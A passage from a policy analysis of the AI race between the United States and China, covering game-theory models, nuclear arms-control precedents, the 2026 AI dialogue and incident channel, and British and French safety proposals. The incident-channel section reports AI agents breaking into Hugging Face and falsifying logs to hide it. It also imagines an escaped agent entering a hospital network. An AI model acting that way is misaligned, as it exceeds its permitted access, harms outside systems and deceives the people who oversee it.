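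This result counts against openness between rivals, though Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy makes trust and agreements harder. But an inspector who reports only whether a rival is keeping to a limit reveals much less than one who reports how far the rival has got. In the model, high enmity also makes a race more likely, because teams with full enmity consider a disaster no worse than losing.

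Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop that limit, so catastrophe can be much worse than defeat, even between bitter rivals. Their two states choose between racing, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and pausing to make development as safe as possible. For evenly matched states, where the loser gets nothing and chance plays a small part, the formulas give two thresholds. Each state will pause if the other does once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good, and will pause whatever the other does once it is about 8.9 times as bad. Between these thresholds, each state's choice depends on whether it trusts the other to pause. When chance plays a larger part, both thresholds fall, because cutting corners gives less of an advantage.

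When one state is ahead, it becomes more willing to pause, since it will probably win anyway. The state behind can win only by taking risks, so its first threshold rises from 1.6 towards 4.2. Roussel and colleagues call the result "Subversion", in which a responsible leader slows down and the other state races.

Human extinction would presumably exceed all these thresholds, so the outcome depends on whether governments believe the 15% figure, which comes from surveys of AI researchers rather than from measurement. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising, citing open letters, polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the first AI safety summit that year. These are decent evidence of what scientists and the public think, but weak evidence of what the present American government thinks. Their preprint has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors work with the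 Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. The states in its model also decide only once, so neither can respond when the other breaks a pause.

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, found a similar dividing line for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace people in most economic and military tasks. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) conclude that countries are likely to accelerate when the gain from being first exceeds the perceived risk of hurrying. If the risk is larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Root (2026), also at RAND, found in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and loss of control to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

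### Would both powers rather hold back?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence to argue that it is a stag hunt. Someone who wants America to race must believe that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that other governments know this. Those governments would then have good reason to attack the project before it succeeds. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also be a mortal danger to its makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's courts and legislature, so a country that raced to defend democracy might lose its own. Given these dangers, both powers should prefer that nobody builds the system.

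The argument works well against the view that the race is an ordinary contest with a prize at the end, but it is less conclusive about how much trust restraint requires. Read in line with their text, the payoff table in Katzke and Futerman gives each state 10 for mutual restraint and 1 for a mutual race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the one left behind gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is more than one in nine, which is why they can say that verification needn't be perfect. But the table makes being left behind only slightly worse than a mutual race, although they assume that states treat domination as the worst possible outcome. In the worked example at a 30% risk, which treats domination as a greater loss, a state had to be 64% confident that its rival would hold back.

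Katzke and Futerman concede that a state acting alone may rationally choose to build advanced AI. In their example, the American government sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds. An agreement would change that decision only if it reduced the chance of China building to below 10%.

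Given how costly arms races are, we would expect more agreements to avoid them. Katzke and Futerman draw their explanation from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that monitoring thorough enough to prove a state is complying may also reveal enough to endanger it. The problem is worst for technologies that armies and civilians use in much the same form. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would avoid this problem, since developing it would require the very largest data centres and no economy would depend on it yet. That seems optimistic. American companies are pursuing superintelligence by improving the same general-purpose models they sell to businesses, so an inspector might struggle to distinguish that work from ordinary product development.

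### Negotiating from a lead

Some people think an agreement would be good but want their country to get well ahead first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that America should compete hard because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He thought America could use part of its lead for safety work when AI development became dangerous, and could set the terms of an international safety regime from a position of strength.

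Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, holds a milder version. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, says he worked hard in office to keep America ahead, and he expects both countries to go on competing for the lead. But he wants senior officials to negotiate about the risks now, while the competition continues. His proposal drops the order of events in Aschenbrenner's plan, which is the plan's most doubtful part.

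Jervis argued that states find it easier to cooperate when they could withstand being cheated, because they can wait and see what the other side does. In the debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had a big enough margin of safety to survive even if the Soviet Union got ahead. Similarly, a country nine months ahead in AI can risk an agreement that would be too dangerous with a lead of nine days. But Jervis added that this works badly when a state's safety comes from being stronger than everyone else, since it can then exploit them.

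Suppose that in the worked example the leading power would win a mutual race 80% of the time. At a 10% risk of catastrophe, the race is worth 43 to the leader and −38 to its rival. The rival would accept almost any terms, which gives the leader bargaining power. But the leader now does better from the race than from equal restraint, which is worth 40, so it has little reason to offer such terms. It would prefer equal restraint again only if the risk rose above about 11%. The example suggests that a lead helps to produce an agreement only if the leader remains worried about the technology.

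Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that the present administration is worried enough. They also object that Aschenbrenner assumed China would not start a war to prevent an American victory, and would afterwards give in or be easy to disarm. Katzke and Futerman's logic strengthens this objection, because it implies that a state can race without much danger of war only if its rivals don't grasp the stakes, don't know about the project, or think they can win. Huge data centres are hard to hide, and a comfortable lead removes the rivals' hope of winning. But both countries have nuclear weapons, which may deter war, and Rendall and colleagues admit that leaders who regard superintelligence as science fiction are unlikely to fight over it.

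It is also unclear whether China is racing. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who believes that claims of a Chinese race for superintelligence come almost entirely from people associated with the United States. However, Roussel and colleagues note that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, though a company's plan doesn't show that the government is racing. Washington has also been inconsistent, since it has let Nvidia sell some powerful chips to China.

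Talk of a race could still start one. In September 2026, according to Rendall and colleagues, President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said America was leading China and would stay ahead. Jervis, by contrast, advised a state that wants cooperation to play down what it would gain by exploiting the other side.

A country can also make itself harder to hurt without trying to win. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that America strengthen its AI industry against shocks and prepare to counter AI-enabled weapons, however fast AI develops. Such measures reduce the harm from being cheated, which Jervis considered the main force behind the security dilemma. But if both sides adopt them, cheating becomes harder to deter. In the worked example, cutting the harm from domination from 50 to 10 makes it safer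 to trust a rival, but it also gives a cheat less to fear from the race that follows. At a 10% risk of catastrophe, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 44% to 61%.

### Lessons from nuclear arms control

The Cold War is the best-documented case of two rivals who restrained a dangerous technology while competing over it. In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), Kissinger and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison ask what American and Chinese leaders could learn from that period.

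Encouragingly, enemies can share particular interests. Washington and Moscow agreed informally not to interfere with each other's surveillance, and they banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere to protect their own people from fallout. In 1972 they limited missile defences so that neither would feel pressure to strike first in a crisis. They also worked together to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Each wanted the other to guard its weapons well, since terrorists who stole a Soviet bomb could use it against America.

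Kissinger and Allison write that no great power has ever forgone a technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival. The Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international ownership of atomic weapons in 1946, and Britain and France built their own bombs despite American protection. For the same reason, Kissinger and Allison expect the failure of a pause in AI development, a ban or a global controlling body, all of which would require leading states to give up sovereignty. They made a more modest proposal, that Biden and Xi Jinping meet privately, compare their views of the risks and appoint a group of scientists to advise them. Formal negotiations and an international agency would follow.

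They already saw three differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Companies lead the work on AI, nobody can count it as they count missiles, and it moves too fast for decades of negotiation. Sullivan, writing with experience of talks with China, lists five:

- Checking what an algorithm can do is much harder than counting warheads.
- There is a fairly clear line between a power station and a bomb, but one AI model can both advance science and help to kill people.
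- Arms control dealt mainly with threats between states. AI also brings threats from terrorists and from systems that pursue aims their makers never intended.
- Many competing private companies, at least in America, have to take part in any solution.
- Negotiators roughly knew what a nuclear weapon would do. Experts on AI disagree about whether it is a normal technology that will take decades to spread or whether superintelligence is a few years away.

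### Which lessons still apply

The lesson about narrow agreements holds up best, because such agreements need neither trust nor a shared view of the future. Jervis adds that if states split one large bargain into a series of small ones, each can see whether the other has kept its word and loses little from a single betrayal. But by Sullivan's account, agreeing on one sentence about keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons took more than a year. At that pace, a series of small agreements could fall several generations of models behind.

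As with nuclear weapons, rival powers share an interest in keeping dangerous AI from others, but this interest is much harder to act on. A country that wanted a bomb had to enrich uranium, which takes large plants and rare materials, whereas anyone can download a strong open-weight AI model. Washington and Beijing may both fear a terrorist with a capable model, but before they could act on that fear together, they would have to agree on whether their companies may publish weights.

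The most serious objection to any halt is the claim that great powers never forgo a threatening technology. The long record behind this claim is mostly of weapons that threatened someone other than their builder. In terms of the worked example, building a nuclear bomb carried almost no risk of catastrophe for the builder, so the temptation to race was strong. Superintelligence differs in this respect if loss of control is a real possibility. The 1972 limits on missile defences also show that two great powers could give up most of a capability that each wanted, once they saw that it made both less safe. But a government that thinks it can control whatever it builds will behave as Kissinger and Allison predict.

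Governments don't yet agree on what an AI disaster would look like. In 1962 American intelligence estimated that Soviet retaliation might kill 62 million Americans even after a successful American first strike. Leaders on both sides could understand such a figure, and each knew that the other understood it. No comparable estimate exists for loss of control of AI. If one government puts the risk at 2% and the other at 30%, the first will think the race is worth winning while the second thinks it is too dangerous to run, and an agreement that would suit two worried governments won't hold between them.

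This complicates the case for joint safety research, which looks like the easiest thing to agree on. Rendall and colleagues think such research might succeed even if other efforts fail, and that it would help whoever first builds superintelligence do so safely. It is plainly worth having for powers that are already racing. In the worked example, cutting the risk from 30% to 10% raises the value of a mutual race from −42.5 to 2.5. But for powers that are holding back out of fear, the same research turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Joint work on measuring the risk has a better chance of helping in both cases, at least if the risk turns out to be high.

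## What have the United States and China agreed so far?

The United States and China have agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. By early December 2026, neither had publicly accepted any limit on the AI it develops. The one commitment on military AI that both have announced dates from 2024 and covers only nuclear weapons. On television in November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent described a broader commitment on major military actions, but his account is the only evidence for it.

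| Date | Event | Status of the result |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Talks in Geneva | No decisions and no joint statement |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons | One sentence that both sides announced, but no formal agreement |
| May 2026 | Trump's visit to Beijing | Both sides confirmed that they would start an AI dialogue |
| September 2026 | First round of the dialogue, then Xi's visit to Washington | Both governments confirmed an incident channel, without publishing rules for it |
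| November 2026 | Meeting in Shenzhen | China's written account has a general call by Xi for human control; only Bessent has described an understanding on military AI |

### From Geneva to Beijing

Officials from the two governments first met to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Biden and Xi had agreed to such talks. China-US Focus (2024) reported that the meeting produced no decisions, deliverables or joint statement, though both governments said they were satisfied with the exchange. According to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings commentary by MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the conversation drifted towards politics and trade.

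In November 2024 Biden and Xi each declared that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that this was not a formal agreement and that neither side's restraint depended on the other's. The two governments negotiated only over when and how to announce the declarations. The declarations also do not cover what happens before the decision. If AI software misidentified a flock of birds as incoming missiles and a president ordered a launch in response, a human would still have made the decision.

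Official contact on AI safety then stopped until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue* (2026). Both governments confirmed afterwards that they would start a dialogue, but described it differently. Bessent spoke of a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors". A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that the two countries should work together on both developing and governing AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Bessent's aim is narrower, which would make it easier to reach, but most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download them.

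### The September dialogue and the incident channel

The first round took place in the United States in September, shortly before Xi's state visit. The Reuters report *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) called it the first official meeting devoted exclusively to AI since Trump's return to office. However, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, placed the exchanges within trade consultations. It called them candid, in-depth and constructive, which is diplomatic language for serious talks that produced no result.

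Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that before the two presidents met, American officials announced plans for an incident line, but the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The most detailed text is a White House fact sheet of 25 September, quoted in AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). It describes a "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, a further exchange by November and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. China also confirmed the channel. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), both governments also promised faster work on military crisis communications, which is a separate project.

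The White House added that the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of AI. Chinese sources have not done so consistently, and a November column in the business magazine Caixin still called the talks the China-US AI dialogue. If officials took the term literally, its definition would affect what the channel covers. The Trump administration uses it loosely, so the channel would apply to models now in use, but under researchers' stricter definition there might be nothing to report yet.

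By mid-November the channel was still a plan. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings and that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He gave no start date for the channel and no details of how officials would handle an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, 2026).

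It is unclear whether the November round took place. On 21 November, the Taiwanese outlet UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed the date as 27 November. Three days later, Caixin's column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still listed the meeting as due that month. The two governments' deadlines may also differ. The White House promised an exchange by November, while UDN reports that the two sides had settled on the fourth quarter, so a December meeting would miss only the White House's deadline.

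### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies in Shenzhen. China's written account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. The account doesn't mention military AI, the dialogue or the incident channel.

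The next day Bessent told the American broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, confirmed that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. Bessent described it in several ways, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report republished by AsiaOne. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that no major operation "should be launched without a human being involved". A drone that picks its own targets during a battle would break the first rule but might comply with the last if a human had launched the operation.

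TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted on 28 November that neither government had explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. An officer who approves every recommendation within seconds still counts as "involved", and the other country could not tell how much thought the officer had given each one.

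Bessent may still be right despite the missing text. Xi's words about human control are general enough to cover armed forces, and the presidents may well have agreed on the principle in conversation. But they were willing to put another security commitment in writing. On the same day, they and Russia's president declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). The understanding on military AI has a weaker status than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, which both sides announced, until China confirms it.

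### How an incident channel would work

Public statements don't cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out. Several experts described the likely parts to VOA. To see how those parts would fit together, suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, escapes from a test at an American company and gets into a Shanghai hospital's network.

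First, the company has to tell the American government. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says both countries would need rules that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. But the company may not know what has happened. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, they tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A company that does know may hesitate to report an incident, since doing so can lead to investigations and lawsuits. If the agent runs on an open-weight model that somebody has downloaded, the model's developer will probably never find out about the incident. This is a bigger gap for China than for the United States.

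Officials then decide whether the incident is serious enough to pass on. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Under Triolo's lower threshold, officials would send the warning when the agent entered the hospital's network, perhaps in time to stop it, while under Chan's they might have to wait until the computers failed. But a low threshold would produce many alerts about minor intrusions, and recipients might stop reading them carefully.

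Someone must then have the authority to send the message at any hour. If several departments must first approve the text, the agent may finish before they do. Chinese engineers would also want to know how the agent got in and what it can do, but sharing this would give a rival information about a weakness in common software and an unreleased American model. Triolo thinks the channel would last only if the two sides can protect such information. A government may also prefer to say nothing if it sees an advantage in leaving its rival unsure about an accident, as happened with GPT-5.2 in Payne's war games.

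Technical staff in China would then check the warning. They could confirm the intrusion and perhaps trace it to the company's servers, but that wouldn't show whether somebody had ordered it. They would probably ask for the agent's instructions and logs, which the company might refuse to hand over and the agent might have altered. Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks with AI, and a government that had ordered an attack could use the channel to call it an accident. The timing of the warning would be better evidence. An attacker has little reason to alert the hospital before the damage is done, or to help its engineers shut the agent down.

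Finally, the leaders have to hear of the gravest incidents. Sisson would quickly send them any that affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. But they may hear first from a general who assumes an attack, and the other side may not answer a call. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The planned military crisis line complicates this further, because an AI agent that entered a military network would fall under both channels.

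Small chances of failure add up over five steps. If each step worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence would work 59% of the time. At 80% each, it would work about a third of the time. These figures are invented, and a late or incomplete warning could still be useful, but the calculation suggests that the governments should rehearse the sequence before they need it.

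### Two Soviet-American precedents

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow sometimes took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, known as the hotline. It used teleprinters because written messages are harder to misunderstand than telephone calls through interpreters. Operators tested it every hour.

The hotline proved useful on 8 June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the Liberty, during the Six-Day War. President Johnson used it to tell Soviet leaders that American aircraft were flying to the scene only to investigate. Soviet forces could see the aircraft, so he only had to explain why they were there. After an AI incident, the other side might not know who had acted, so a warning would have to explain much more.

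The 1963 arrangement didn't oblige either side to use the hotline. The Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, which the two governments signed in September 1971, added several duties:

- Each side would maintain its own safeguards against the accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.
- It would notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war.
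- If the weapon was its own, it would make every effort to render it harmless or destroy it.
- It would report unidentified objects on its missile warning systems, and signs of interference with those systems, if they could create such a risk.
- It would give advance notice of missile tests that went beyond its own territory in the other's direction.

Most of these duties would suit AI. A government could promise to report an escaped agent, to help stop it, and to announce large cyber tests that the other side might mistake for an attack. The 1971 threshold, which depended mainly on whether an incident could lead to war, is also useful. An AI agreement could cover any incident that might make the other government suspect an attack, a definition that new models wouldn't make outdated. The Shanghai hospital incident would probably meet it as soon as the agent entered the network.

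By comparison, the September 2026 arrangement is less substantial. It creates no published duty to report anything, whereas even the 1963 memorandum had an annex on the cables and equipment. The Soviet-American agreement also covered an easier subject, because governments owned all the weapons and an accidental nuclear explosion would have been rare and unmistakable. By contrast, companies own the AI agents, and network intrusions happen every day. The Soviet government was slower to disclose an accident when secrecy was possible. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, it made no public announcement for two days, until workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation.

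### What the talks should cover

MacCarthy and Schonander want technical experts from the two governments to meet often and exchange methods, without bargaining. The first topics would be cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable output that could damage critical infrastructure. Each side would explain how it reduces these risks and how it tests for them before a model's release. It would adopt the other's methods only if it thought them worthwhile in their own right, an approach that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel" action. In Foreign Affairs in April 2026, Christina Knight and Scott Singer similarly proposed starting with a shared understanding of the risks and best practices for reducing them.

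The best argument for this approach is that neither side can be cheated, because a government that improves its own tests benefits even if its rival does nothing. Officials on both sides who distrust the other can therefore support the talks. The exchanges would also let engineers meet their counterparts, with whom they might later have to judge whether an alert is genuine.

Parallel action can't end a race, however, if each side would gain by racing while the other held back. A government in a prisoner's dilemma may learn a great deal from its rival's experts and still choose to race. The exchange could change its choice only if it convinced the government that catastrophe was much more likely than it had thought. Some of the material is also hard to share safely, because a good test of whether a model can attack a power grid partly describes how to do it. MacCarthy and Schonander accept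 that red lines might come later, once the two sides have built some trust, but Sullivan spent more than a year on one sentence, which suggests that this could take too long.

Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that the talks should deal with loss of control first. The think tank, which is close to the Democratic Party, wants the governments to discuss "pacing", which means slowing AI development enough for safety work to keep up. It proposed five results for September:

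- an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns;
- a definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify pacing;
- a working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting;
- a joint declaration that research on keeping AI under control should be public;
- a joint statement by the two presidents.

The think tank's argument relies on China's self-interest rather than on trust. It argues that the Communist Party cares most about staying in power, which an uncontrolled AI could threaten, and that Beijing probably fears an accident at an American company more than one at a Chinese company. China would then have a reason to find out how the United States prevents such accidents. This is plausible, but it is an inference about the Party's thinking, and the public evidence for it is mostly general language from Xi about human control.

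The governments have agreed on the red phone and on further talks, but neither has said those talks are about pacing. On 8 September Bessent rejected a pause because, he said, "the Chinese won't pause". The Center for American Progress replies that Chinese cooperation could change this calculation, but admits it might not. Nobody will know whether it would until China makes an offer, and Bessent's statement gives China little reason to make one.

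The hardest item may be defining a genuine security threat. The phrase comes from a post by China's state broadcaster, China Central Television, which called for distinguishing such threats from "merely technological competition". The United States defends its chip controls as a security measure, while China sees them as an attempt to hold it back, so the two could accept the distinction but disagree about how to apply it. Unofficial talks have done some of the preparatory work. At a meeting in Dubai in November 2025, American and Chinese experts worked through cases and terms related to loss of control, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025).

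The same post demanded that the United States first prove that any rules bind its own companies. The Center for American Progress thinks rules mostly do bind them already. In June the US government applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, and Anthropic temporarily withdrew both models. Chinese open-weight models face no comparable American restriction. But the framework for reviewing American models is secret, so Beijing can't check how strict it is.

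Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship can accommodate, VOA reports. America is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither wants to settle for its present position. McGuire still thinks dialogue could build confidence and help both sides understand the risks. MacCarthy and Schonander quote him as wanting to go further, with agreements that would place "some constraints" on China's AI and "modest constraints" on America's.

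Events since September fit McGuire's estimate better than the Center for American Progress' hopes. The two governments added no written AI commitment in Shenzhen and still hadn't announced when the incident channel would start. But two months is a short time in diplomacy, and what they are willing to agree to can change. After two years without official AI talks, they confirmed the channel a little over four months after the Beijing summit. A serious accident might make them move faster again, or make them blame each other.

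Both proposals could also sensibly begin with the same meeting. The Center for American Progress suggests that the American side open with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face incident and take questions. This would be the kind of expert exchange that MacCarthy and Schonander want, and it would raise the subject of loss of control without asking either side for a concession.

### The chip controls of 16 November

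Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American AI chips in other countries' data centres. The rule requires licences to ship these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. It took effect on 19 November, the day the presidents met. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States went ahead with it.

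Chinese companies can still buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, under licence. Bessent says they have ordered few because China is trying to build its own supply. Trump suggested that the newer Blackwell chips might follow in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. The policy is meant to keep China behind while still allowing it to buy some chips.

MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep export controls out of the AI talks. McGuire agrees, although he also wants tighter controls. Keeping the two separate protects the talks from a dispute they can't settle. It also reassures the United States that China isn't using safety as a cover to win more chips, and China that the United States isn't using it to hold back Chinese AI. The leaders seem to have followed this advice, at least in public. In May the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that chip controls were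 not a major topic in Beijing, and in November they did not appear in Trump's opening remarks or China's written account.

In practice the separation between the AI talks and the trade talks is fragile. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who lead their countries' trade negotiations, also led the AI dialogue in September, and UDN reports that the two sides used the trade consultations to prepare for the next round. If China carried out its countermeasures and those consultations broke down, the AI talks would probably stop too. The arrangement's one advantage is that both officials have direct access to their presidents. But an incident channel should keep working when relations are bad, so it would be safer if technical agencies that don't negotiate over tariffs ran it.

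The separation would also make it harder for the two countries to negotiate real limits on AI, if they ever want them. Chips are among the few things that Washington could offer Beijing in return for accepting such limits, and negotiators can't offer them in a forum that excludes them. Excluding chips makes sense for exchanging test methods and warnings, where neither side has to give anything up, but less sense for negotiating who may train what, because the export controls already limit what China can train but not what American companies can.

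Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The negotiators who would have to settle the rules of the incident channel will therefore also be trying to save the truce.

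## What are other states and the United Nations proposing?

Most countries have no part in the talks between Washington and Beijing, although an AI accident could easily affect them. After an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health website, Australia's government called the disclosure of the incident inadequate, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). In November 2026, France, the United Nations and Britain each proposed a plan for common rules. All three plans cover testing, disclosure and emergencies, but none limits how capable a model may become.

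### The Manchester Compact

Britain will chair the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September that he would use the position to seek a single set of global principles and standards for AI, as the Lithuanian news site diena.lt's *Andy Burnhamas* reported. He thinks Britain can be an "honest broker" because it has ties with the European Union, the United States and China, and expertise of its own (Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that he wanted the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" at its summit in that city, which IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* dates to 27–28 November 2027. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four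 guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves the public, for instance in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham based his case on a letter from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models. Its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), sent him *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* on 29 November, and he published it the next day. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes its main points. The directors wrote that the prospect of recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent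 months". They believe AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they "remain highly uncertain". They also see "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

If nobody can show that a much more capable system would stay under control, a government that took the first guardrail literally would have to stop companies from building one until somebody could show this. Burnham hasn't proposed that, so he may mean the guardrail as an aim rather than a condition.

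Burnham has also not said which models the compact would cover, who would choose the independent experts, or what would happen to a developer that refused to let them in. It is unclear how the fourth guardrail would apply to open-weight models, which bad actors can download too. According to *India's message clear, trade should be trusted* (Mohan, 2025), India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, proposed his own global AI compact at the 2025 G20 summit and supported open-source technology there. The members could therefore agree on Burnham's wording and still disagree about whether a company may release a dangerous model.

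AISI is supposed to fill in some of this. Burnham's office promised that it would publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December, but there was no sign of them by 4 December. On 3 December, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was still talking about standards that Britain would develop with India and other countries (ANI's *UK to Work With India on Developing International AI Safety Standards*). The Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December, are separate from these standards and came out of a meeting of AI leaders that King Charles hosted in Scotland in September. They aren't meant to prescribe a system of regulation, according to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026).

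The standards will probably be advisory at first. In October, the AI Security Institute said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was aiming for best practice that could later inform formal standards, and that it was not trying to mandate requirements. Governments would have to turn any of it into law themselves.

The timetable is a problem too, and Burnham has conceded that the world can't wait for the 2027 summit. By then, if open-weight models keep improving at their recent pace, anyone with the hardware will be able to download the equivalent of today's best closed model.

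### The Paris Call

French president Emmanuel Macron already has signatures for the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it on 9 November, as did the heads of ten companies. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Two weeks later Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

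ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of the promises. Developers of advanced models promise to publish what they know about their systems' abilities, limitations and risks. They will also set up ways to interrupt the systems, strengthen internal oversight, and help qualified outsiders evaluate the systems. Governments will clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders, and they plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories will build a common evaluation framework that covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They will publish non-sensitive results in a shared public repository and improve early warning of serious incidents.

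These promises are more specific than the four guardrails, but nothing enforces them. The French presidency's communiqué sets no timetable or sanctions (Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026)). A company could claim to have kept its promise after letting one friendly expert look at one model.

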